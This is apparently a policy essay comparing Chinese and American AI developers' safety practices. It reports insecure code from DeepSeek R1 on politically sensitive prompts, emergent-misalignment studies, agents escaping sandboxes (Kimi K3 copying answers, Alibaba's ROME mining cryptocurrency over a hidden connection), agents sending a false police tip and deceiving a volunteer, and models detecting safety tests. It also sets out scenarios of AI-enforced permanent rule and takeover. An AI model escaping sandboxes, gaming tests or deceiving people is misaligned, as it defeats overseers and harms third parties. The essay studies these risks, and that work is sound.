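That figure is less certain than it looks because each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250, chance alone would produce a rise this large about 1.5% of the time. Among 120 descriptions, about two would show such a rise even if none had any effect. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and chance results would not be expected to cluster on groups that Beijing dislikes.

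More seriously, CrowdStrike gives the Western models' error rates only for requests without the political descriptions. Those models might also write worse code for unusual clients. CrowdStrike also sells protection against security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. No independent replication appears to have been published in the year since, although the company published its list of descriptions, so another team could repeat the test fairly cheaply.

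CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate these groups with something bad, so that it behaved badly when they came up. Alternatively, R1's poor code for Tibet could be a weaker form of refusal. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning.

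R1's bad code matters more for the risk of losing control if the model could tell that the code was bad. Knowingly giving some users worse code would be sabotage, whereas writing worse code because a sensitive word disrupted the model would only make it unreliable. Researchers could ask R1 to judge the security of its own code, as Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen to judge its own answers.

Two findings about one model count against a general tendency to deceive. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found that its coding bias was often stronger than R1's. But Casademunt and colleagues found that the same model stated far fewer falsehoods on censored subjects. If a general tendency to deceive caused both problems, a model with more of one should also have more of the other.

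Developers read a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions, but in the Falun Gong cases R1's reasoning did not predict what it would do. It included a plan to help, and R1 then refused. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that a sensitive question within a larger task can make R1 stop reasoning step by step. Developers who relied on this reasoning to monitor the model would then have less to read.

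### How narrow training can spread

CrowdStrike suspects emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. In about 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious advice or made claims such as that AI should enslave humans, which the original model never did. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had openly requested for a class. It therefore depended on what the insecure code implied about the assistant writing it.

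Training a model on false answers can have the same effect as training it on bad code. OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on wrong answers to math problems, then pressured it to contradict facts it could otherwise state. It scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 after training on correct answers. Training on wrong medical advice lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0.

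Even a little bad data sometimes made a model less honest. When 1% of the training examples contained bad medical advice, the honesty of one Qwen model fell by a quarter. But Llama's honesty fell by only 8% in the same test, and on a separate test of deception, Llama did slightly better with 5% bad data than with none. Several of the researchers work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Chinese safety researchers evidently know about the problem, although this study used errors in code, math and medicine, not politics.

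Training a model on politically slanted answers about one topic can also shift its opinions on others, even when every answer is defensible. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-wing or left-wing answers. The model's opinions on criminal justice and the environment moved in the same political direction as the answers, while its opinion of jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The study measured ideology, and most of its training data contained no known falsehoods, so it cannot show whether censorship leads to deception.

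### A liar or a spokesman

A common explanation of emergent misalignment is that a language model can imitate many characters, and training makes it more likely to imitate whichever one would most plausibly have written the training examples. A model trained to deny that soldiers killed protesters in 1989 might therefore imitate a habitual liar, who would also lie about a failed safety test, or a government spokesman, who repeats the official position on politics but is truthful about computer code.

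Suppose these two characters are equally likely at first. The spokesman would give the approved answer to a political question 90% of the time, and the liar, who lies less predictably, 50% of the time. After ten approved answers, the spokesman is more likely than the liar by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 357.

With these invented numbers, party-line training would hardly affect honesty on other subjects. Chinese models also learn from huge numbers of truthful answers on those subjects, which the spokesman would be much more likely to give than the liar. If both characters gave the approved answer equally often, the political examples could not distinguish them, and the result would depend on the rest of the training.

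Some evidence suggests that a model might store the party line separately and follow it without changing how it handles everything else. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in both R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that a Qwen model whose refusals had been removed still gave strongly pro-party answers, so removing one part of political censorship can leave another in place.

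A model that acts like a spokesman only on certain subjects could still be dangerous. When Betley and colleagues added a trigger to the insecure-code examples, the model became misaligned only when the trigger was present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a common remedy can hide the problem in a similar way. Models that behaved well on standard tests became misaligned when given harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. If political words work as a trigger, CrowdStrike's result would fit this pattern, and a safety test that never mentioned politics would miss the problem.

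Nobody can yet settle this by reasoning alone. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show one of 24 traits at a time and measured the other 23. The other traits changed about a quarter as much as the intended one, often in surprising directions. For example, training a model to cooperate made it more willing to carry out harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of these changes only 64% of the time.

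### Western models also withhold and mislead

American developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the refusals sometimes follow the laws of authoritarian states. Meta's Oversight Board, which is independent of the company, tested ten models, nearly all American. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that the models refused 34% of requests to criticize politicians in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two American models refused none of the requests, so safety training does not inevitably cause this behavior.

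Most safety refusals are less worrying than false answers, because the model withholds information, such as how to make nerve gas, without saying anything false. But commercial training can produce falsehoods too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two small Llama models before and after training to satisfy users. The share of answers that made a positive claim about a product rose from 12% to 68% when the evidence was negative, and from 21% to 85% when there was no evidence either way.

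Training American models to be politically neutral may also hide their opinions without removing them. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined Llama 3.1 8B and found that partisan structure from its early training remained after neutrality training but no longer affected its answers. The model is not lying, but neutral answers are weak evidence of what a model contains.

If party-line training does make models deceptive, Chinese developers would have an additional source of a problem that American developers already have. This source could be minor, because the party line applies to relatively few subjects, while companies train models to please customers on almost every subject.

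### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the link by giving several copies of one base model the same ordinary training and adding a different set of examples for each copy.

| Added examples | What more deception elsewhere would suggest |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, since this copy is the baseline |
| True answers about Chinese politics | Political training of any kind has side effects |
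| Refusals of the same questions | Learning to withhold information is enough |
| Approved answers that leave out key facts | Learning to mislead by omission is enough |
| False approved answers | Party-line falsehoods spread |
| False answers about sports history | Falsehoods spread whatever their subject |
| Bad medical advice | The tests can detect a known cause of deception |

Every training set would need the same number of examples in the same style. The researchers would first confirm that the base model could state the facts it would learn to deny. After training, they would test whether each copy lied under pressure, hid its abilities, concealed its mistakes or wrote insecure code. They would run each test in Chinese and English, with and without political words, to catch behavior that appears only after a trigger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides questions they could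 use to distinguish different kinds of misalignment.

The researchers would need about 1,250 independent questions per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deception from 25% to 30%. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Hunter and colleagues found that models drift in characteristic ways whatever trait they are trained to have, which is another reason to include the harmless sets.

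A second version could also vary the text used in the model's early training, as Chinese developers do when they filter out forbidden material. Filtering might make the model more honest in one sense, because its training text would contain fewer facts that contradict the approved answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has already tested models trained on different mixtures of text, so this version is feasible, though more expensive.

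A university could run the first version of the experiment on a small open-weight model, but the result might not hold for the most capable models. Chinese developers are better placed to test those because they already have the approved answers and the computing power. If they found that the party's rules made models more deceptive, they would have to report this to the officials who wrote the rules.

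## How Chinese and American AI developers handle safety failures

AI developers usually see faults in their models before any government does. Much therefore depends on what they test for, whom they tell and whether they will hold back a product. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies, not including Moonshot.

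| Company | Overall score | Published safety framework | Tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testing before release | Published whistleblower policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | No | Hacking benchmark only | None | No |
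| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | None reported | None reported | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Some | None reported | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | None reported | None reported | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | No | None reported | None reported | No |

The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and even Anthropic earned only a C+. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the American companies' scores differ from one another by more than the two averages do, and a French company scored lowest.

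### Policies and tests

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company looks for and what it will do if a model has them. The leading American developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, hack into networks, automate AI research or deceive its developers. They also let some outsiders examine their models. For example, before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute examine a version of it for signs of misalignment.

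Alibaba and DeepSeek published nothing comparable about their flagship models in the index. Z.AI reported how well GLM-5 finds security flaws, but presented this as a measure of skill rather than risk.

Part of the gap arises because companies score higher on the index for having voluntary policies and for answering the institute's questionnaire. Voluntary policies are common among American companies, while Chinese companies tend to wait for state standards. Z.AI returned the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. To correct for the difference in regulation, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of China's rules, and one reviewer, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing. The index's publisher also acknowledges that it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. Even so, China's binding rules do not require tests for deception or escape, so a company that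 follows them all may never have run such tests.

Chinese researchers know how to test models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed further or released until the danger is under control. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as copying themselves and scheming against their users. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed a yellow one. Those results are now old, and companies are not required to follow the framework. Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) found that Chinese safety research was growing quickly but few leading developers published safety results with their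 new models.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described a similar divide between China's national safety association, which did not test models itself, and several of its member institutes, which did. Some of these institutes checked for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the testing was sometimes unclear.

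The American frameworks are weaker than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. None of the nine companies has paid an independent expert to check its safety tests, although an Illinois law will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI staff had begun using it. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company before outside testing is finished.

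### What Kimi K3 did

Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test alone and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of its testing environment, according to an updated report in Insurance Journal (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had only written the software for the environment, which anyone can download. Several news reports in August 2026 nevertheless gave the impression that the model had escaped from a British government laboratory. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the environment as the institute's, and The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* noted that the institute had developed it.

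Kimi K3 was supposed to solve hacking problems inside a sandbox, an environment that cuts a model off from the outside world. This one blocked most websites but allowed a few that programmers need for their software. The model explored the network, found that one permitted site also held the answers, and copied them without breaking into anyone's systems.

Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of safeguards and said it had used the software's default settings. The institute blamed the company's test setup. Both may be right, since the sandbox had a gap and the model used it. Whether Kimi K3 understood that it was breaking a rule matters more for the risk of losing control, but that is unclear from the published accounts.

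The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) that Moonshot declined to comment. No Chinese regulator appears to have commented publicly on the case, unless one of the anonymous examples in the next month's national safety framework refers to it.

Moonshot had been more forthcoming before the incident. In a technical report in July, it warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat. It also admitted that agents had repeatedly crashed the machines used in its early experiments, which led it to adopt stricter isolation. The newspaper's report is also evidence of some openness, because censors let the newspaper ask in a headline whether a leading Chinese model was out of control. In the same report, the newspaper assured readers that Chinese models were much worse at hacking than American ones.

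Alibaba disclosed a more alarming case in a 2025 paper about its training system. During training, an agent called ROME began probing the company's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The company's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed it. The researchers could easily have left the episode out of the paper, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with handling it properly.

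### Break-ins and a false police tip

The best-known American failure was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began when an OpenAI agent left its test environment. Anthropic and Meta reported their own failures within weeks. Several of Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of real organizations during tests in which they were told they had no internet access. Meta's Muse Spark reached the internet through a flaw in another company's service.

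These companies then had to answer questions in public. 每日经济新闻 reports that 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI how it had been monitoring its agents, and 22 asked Anthropic what it had done to prevent another intrusion. Senator Bernie Sanders urged the heads of all three companies to stop developing new models. The companies did not stop, but Moonshot does not seem to have faced any similar public questioning.

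In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

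In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, even though it has the highest score in the index. The police department called the delay "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times. A company can disclose only what it has noticed, so a list of its disclosures is also limited by how well it monitors its models.

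Government testers also have safety failures. Britain's institute, UK AISI, reported one in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, which the volunteer refused to do. The agent had not escaped, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some safeguards. But the institute had still let it deceive a stranger. No Chinese state laboratory is known to have published anything similar about its own testing.

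### Models held back or weakened

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a company giving up something for safety when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, no Chinese developer is known to have withheld a finished model because it failed a test for misalignment.

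Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot gave up some of the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about 83% of the improvement it would otherwise have made (48 of 57.5 points).

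That is a real sacrifice, and Moonshot measured it and made it public. But Moonshot did this to stop people from misusing the model. Weaker hacking skills would also make it harder for a misaligned model to escape, but at 81% this one is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. Moonshot also released the weights in November, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

The US government has also held back a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The department used its export powers, which did not require a vote in Congress. The US government therefore appears able to act about as fast as the Chinese government when an existing law applies. However, both orders concerned security rather than misalignment,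 and later versions of Fable are on sale.

### Staff who speak up

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

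Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the three passed on. Either way, the case shows that a written policy may do little to protect people. OpenAI is one of only two companies in the index that publish a whistleblower policy, yet the three said in a joint letter that they feared the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault might now hesitate to tell METR about it.

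The index records similar contradictions at other companies. Meta's written whistleblower policy looks reasonable, but the company has enforced an agreement that forbids a former employee from criticizing it. Alibaba retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault. The reviewers found no whistleblower policy and no reported retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.AI, and they disagreed about how to interpret this. The lack of reported cases could mean that nobody there has been punished or that nobody has dared to complain.

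The three researchers lost their jobs but could still make their case to the international press. A Chinese engineer in the same position could complain to a regulator, but newspapers could cover the dispute only if the censors allowed it. Regulators and other companies learn from such public disputes that something may be wrong, even when nobody can settle who is to blame.

### Why more American failures are known

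The American list is longer and worse. There are three possible reasons, which are that American models fail more often, that they are capable of more serious failures, or that the public hears about more of what goes wrong. The number of known failures is

known failures = tasks × failures per task × share made public.

Suppose American developers give their agents 10,000 risky tasks, and an agent breaks out in one of every 1,000. The companies disclose six of the ten breakouts. Chinese developers give their agents 2,000 such tasks, an agent breaks out in one of every 200, and the companies disclose one of the ten breakouts. The public record would show six times as many American breakouts as Chinese ones, even though the Chinese agents in this invented example are five times as likely to break out on a given task.

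Capability explains some of the difference, because a model that cannot break into a well-defended company will not be reported for doing so. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% at exploiting software flaws, while the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). On the hardest part of the test, Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, whereas the strongest American model completed about 20.

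Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks." Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from a faster race. Thorbecke (2026) quotes Xu's remark in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and calls racing faster the wrong answer.

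Xu is partly right, but ROME, with 30 billion parameters, was small by current standards and still opened an outside connection and took computing power for itself. Chinese models are also showing another warning sign, the ability to tell when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a laboratory called Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models do. This suggests that such behavior comes with capability in either country, and that Chinese developers already face some of the risks Xu thought were still ahead.

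Disclosure probably explains much of the rest. American companies face reporters, lawsuits, members of Congress and, in Anthropic's case, investors who expect to hear about risks. Differences in terminology may also hide some Chinese evidence. Thorbecke cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who argues that many Westerners underestimate Chinese progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

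Whether American models also fail more often per task is unknown, but researchers could find out by putting models from both countries in the same flawed sandbox, with the same instructions, and counting how often each one exploits the flaw. They should match the models by ability, not release date, so they would compare Kimi K3 with an older American model. If Kimi K3 cheated in 30 of 100 attempts and an equally capable American model in 10, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 times. Frontier Security itself expects that other strong reasoning models would find the same shortcut. Models that recognize a test might behave better than usual, so the counts could be too low for both.

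Measuring disclosure requires a different method, one that biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose a company has reported 12 incidents, and outside investigators working separately find 10, of which 6 are on the company's list. The company has then reported 60% of the incidents the investigators found, so the true total is probably around 12 / 0.6, or 20. This estimate will be too low if both lists favor conspicuous incidents, as they probably would. The method also requires investigators with access to the company, and few people in China have both that access and the freedom to publish what they find.

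### If one of these companies led the world

How Chinese companies behave today is a limited guide to how a Chinese company would behave if it led in AI, because the leader would have stronger models and much closer attention from its government. It would also lose the chance, which Moonshot and Alibaba have now, to read about an American accident and fix its own sandboxes before its models could do the same thing.

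Closer state involvement could improve safety. Beijing could pay for the tests that the Shanghai laboratory has already designed and make the company accept them. But it could also classify the results, so a researcher who published another paper like the one on ROME might be revealing a state secret.

Outsiders would probably also have less access to the models. Foreign researchers can test Kimi K3 because Moonshot released its weights. Releasing weights helps a company that is behind win users. A company with the best model would have less reason to do so, and its government might forbid it.

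American companies would face some of the same pressures if the military came to depend on them. An interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children in Iran. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude. Developers who don't know how their models are used in a war cannot report the models' failures there.

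DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, recently put his name to a paper warning that AI agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy." He can publish that warning while DeepSeek is behind, but officials might be less willing to let him publish it about a model that China's lead depended on.

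## Permanent rule by one regime

A regime that kept control of advanced AI might use it to stay in power forever. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the worst version, in which a state forces complete obedience on everyone and lasts for millennia. 80,000 Hours thinks this could be as bad as human extinction or worse, because people would have very little hope of escape.

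### How dictatorships have ended

Most dictatorships have been short. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median life of 14 years. They count a regime as continuing while the same group supplies its leaders under the same basic rules, so a regime can outlast a dictator, and about half the time it does. The median was 8 years for military and personalist regimes, but party regimes last much longer. The Chinese Communist Party has governed for 77 years, slightly longer than the Soviet party did.

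A median regime lifespan of 14 years corresponds to a 5% risk of collapse each year. A regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, 70 times lower, to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the worst regimes had to be short-lived or were just unlucky. He notes, in excerpts published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, that defeat in war ended Nazi rule after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concludes that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. He argues that a totalitarian state will fall behind freer ones unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, but what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore most fears political movement toward a world government and technology that solves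 the succession problem.

Regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office, at least in the short term. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still in place a year later, compared with 43% when a dictator left office in some other way. However, a dictator who dies in office has usually kept his followers' loyalty, so these regimes were probably stable already. One year is also too short to test Caplan's claim. The Soviet regime outlasted Stalin by 38 years, but his successors changed it.

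Coups and revolts have also removed many dictators. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the decade to 2012. The share removed by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. Only 20% of all departures between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy. Some regimes lose power through their own reforms, and according to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, about a quarter of autocracies end with an election.

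### How AI could remove each cause

The most detailed account of how AI could make a regime permanent is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his summary, a dominant government writes a constitution of any length and complexity. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then gives that AGI authority over the police and the army, which by then consist of machines. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme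 Court to interpret the US Constitution.

Digital storage makes this more plausible than a written will does. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given bit. If engineers keep three copies and use the value that at least two share, the chance of a wrong value falls to 0.03%.

With such a system, a dictator would not need a human successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A ruler might also hope to avoid dying. The leader of Kazakhstan spent millions of public money developing a probiotic yogurt drink meant to prolong life, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century.

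Replacing soldiers and workers with machines would make coups easier and weaken strikes and revolts. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could search huge amounts of surveillance data for dissenters, and that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. AI could also help the opposition, for example by making information easier to share.

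A large enough military lead would remove the danger of defeat. A regime could also survive without conquering anyone if defense became much easier than attack. Reform is harder to rule out, because it often comes from people at the top. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet party and then loosened its hold on the country. An AGI that controlled the army and enforced the regime's original constitution could stop a later leader from doing the same.

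A regime would not need all of this at once. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity," in which leaders use ten secure years to gain another 20, and those to gain another 40. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of falling in the first decade. If the risk stayed at 20% per decade, its chance of lasting a century would be 11%. If instead the risk halved with each new period, while the periods doubled in length, the chance of lasting forever would be

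0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … = 65%.

Estimates of the overall danger are much lower. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% over roughly the next century, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Both figures are guesses about totalitarian rule. MacAskill, who is concerned with any set of values that might last, thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future.

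### Permanent rule needs obedient AI

All of these methods require AI that does what the regime wants, so the technical work that prevents a loss of control would also make permanent rule possible. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the routes to a totalitarian regime.

This explains why some writers expect AI to strengthen dictators and others expect it to weaken them. Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, partly because they cannot punish it, as Harari says, and partly because it will put many citizens out of work and leave them angry. MacAskill assumes that developers will have learned to align AI, in which case a regime has much less to fear from the unemployed.

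Suppose an authoritarian regime leads the world in advanced AI, and that whenever its AI is obedient, the regime has a 40% chance of making its rule permanent. If alignment research raises the chance of obedient AI from 50% to 90%, the outcomes change as follows.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% | 10% |
| Permanent rule | 20% | 36% |
| A future that people can still change | 30% | 54% |

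The research makes both permanent rule and an open future more likely. If a loss of control has a value of zero, the research does more good than harm unless permanent rule is more than 1.5 times as bad as an open future is good.

Permanent rule also requires more reliable alignment than ordinary uses do. If the AI enforcing a constitution had a 0.1% chance each year of drifting from its goals, it would have a 37% chance of keeping them for 1,000 years. Comparing the AI with its original version can reveal drift, but not a mistake that was already in the original.

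For example, suppose a party tells its AI to preserve social harmony and trains it on examples in which harmonious places had few complaints. The AI may learn to prevent complaints without addressing their causes. Engineers could ordinarily correct this by retraining the AI, but a regime that wanted permanent rule would forbid anyone to change the AI's goals, because a rival could use the same access to take control of it. The AI would then treat an engineer who tried to fix it as a rebel. Comparing the AI with its original version would not reveal the flaw, because the original had it too.

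If a ruler sets up an AI to enforce his wishes after his death and accept correction from nobody, people will have lost control of it once he dies, with no clear way to regain it. A more careful ruler could let his successors correct the AI, but they could then use that power to reform the state, so he could not guarantee that his regime would last.

AI that reliably enforces rules could also do good. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into the AI that runs their armies and police, if each could verify what the other had done. An autocrat's promise to pause a dangerous project would then be credible, because he could no longer cancel the pause alone.

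### When the safer leader is the worse one

The earlier calculation of expected harm showed that the state less likely to lose control of AI can still be the worse leader. Measuring the value of the future instead makes it easier to include outcomes worse than extinction. Let 1 be the value of the best possible future and 0 the value of a future lost to AI. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 0.4 if state A leads and 0.8 if state B leads. A loses control with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.5. The expected values are

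A: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

B: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

A is safer, but its lead is worth less. Even if A removed all risk of losing control, it would only equal B. This result depends on the numbers, which are invented.

| Assumption | Value if A leads | Value if B leads |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| B's risk of losing control is 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| A relaxes, so its future is worth 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
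| A's rule is worse than extinction, at −0.2 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| B has a 50% chance of becoming like A | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| B is certain to become like A | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| A future lost to AI is worth 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

With the original risks, A is the better leader if its future is worth more than 0.57, or about 71% of the value of B's. Evidence about whistleblowers and safety tests cannot show whether A's future is worth that much, because that evidence concerns only the risks.

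If A's rule is worse than extinction, A's success at controlling AI makes the outcome worse. Removing A's remaining risk of losing control would lower the value of its lead from −0.14 to −0.2. Few people would want to help such a government with AI safety, but to refuse for this reason, they would need to be very confident about how bad its rule would be.

People who prioritize preventing loss of control, whichever state leads, usually think the risk of it is higher. Suppose both states have a 95% chance of losing control. A's lead is then worth 0.02 and B's 0.04, so replacing A with B gains 0.02. Cutting A's risk by ten percentage points gains 0.04, twice as much. With the original numbers, the same cut still gains 0.04, but replacing A with B gains 0.12. People who agree about China may therefore disagree about whether to help Chinese developers with safety if they disagree about how hard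 AI is to control.

The two risks also affect each other. A sole developer would have no rivals to race, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the struggle to become the sole developer could lead everyone to take more risks beforehand. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear which effect is larger, and ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem.

### Human tyranny or AI takeover

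Whether a future lost to AI should be valued at zero is also in dispute. MacAskill notes that AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilization, so calling that outcome bad in the long run requires judging that civilization to be worse than ours. He suspects most readers will make that judgment, but he sees no strong reason to allow it while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

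Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behavior and can watch it more closely. He also argues that people who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful.

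Davidson acknowledges a problem with his own argument, since an AI that seizes power would not be typical either. Suppose humans score 0 on average for the goodness of their values, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems score 1 on average, but people know less about them, so their standard deviation is 2. If only those that score below −1 seize power, the AI systems that do so average about −2.1, which is worse than the human average of about −1.5, even though AI systems as a whole score higher.

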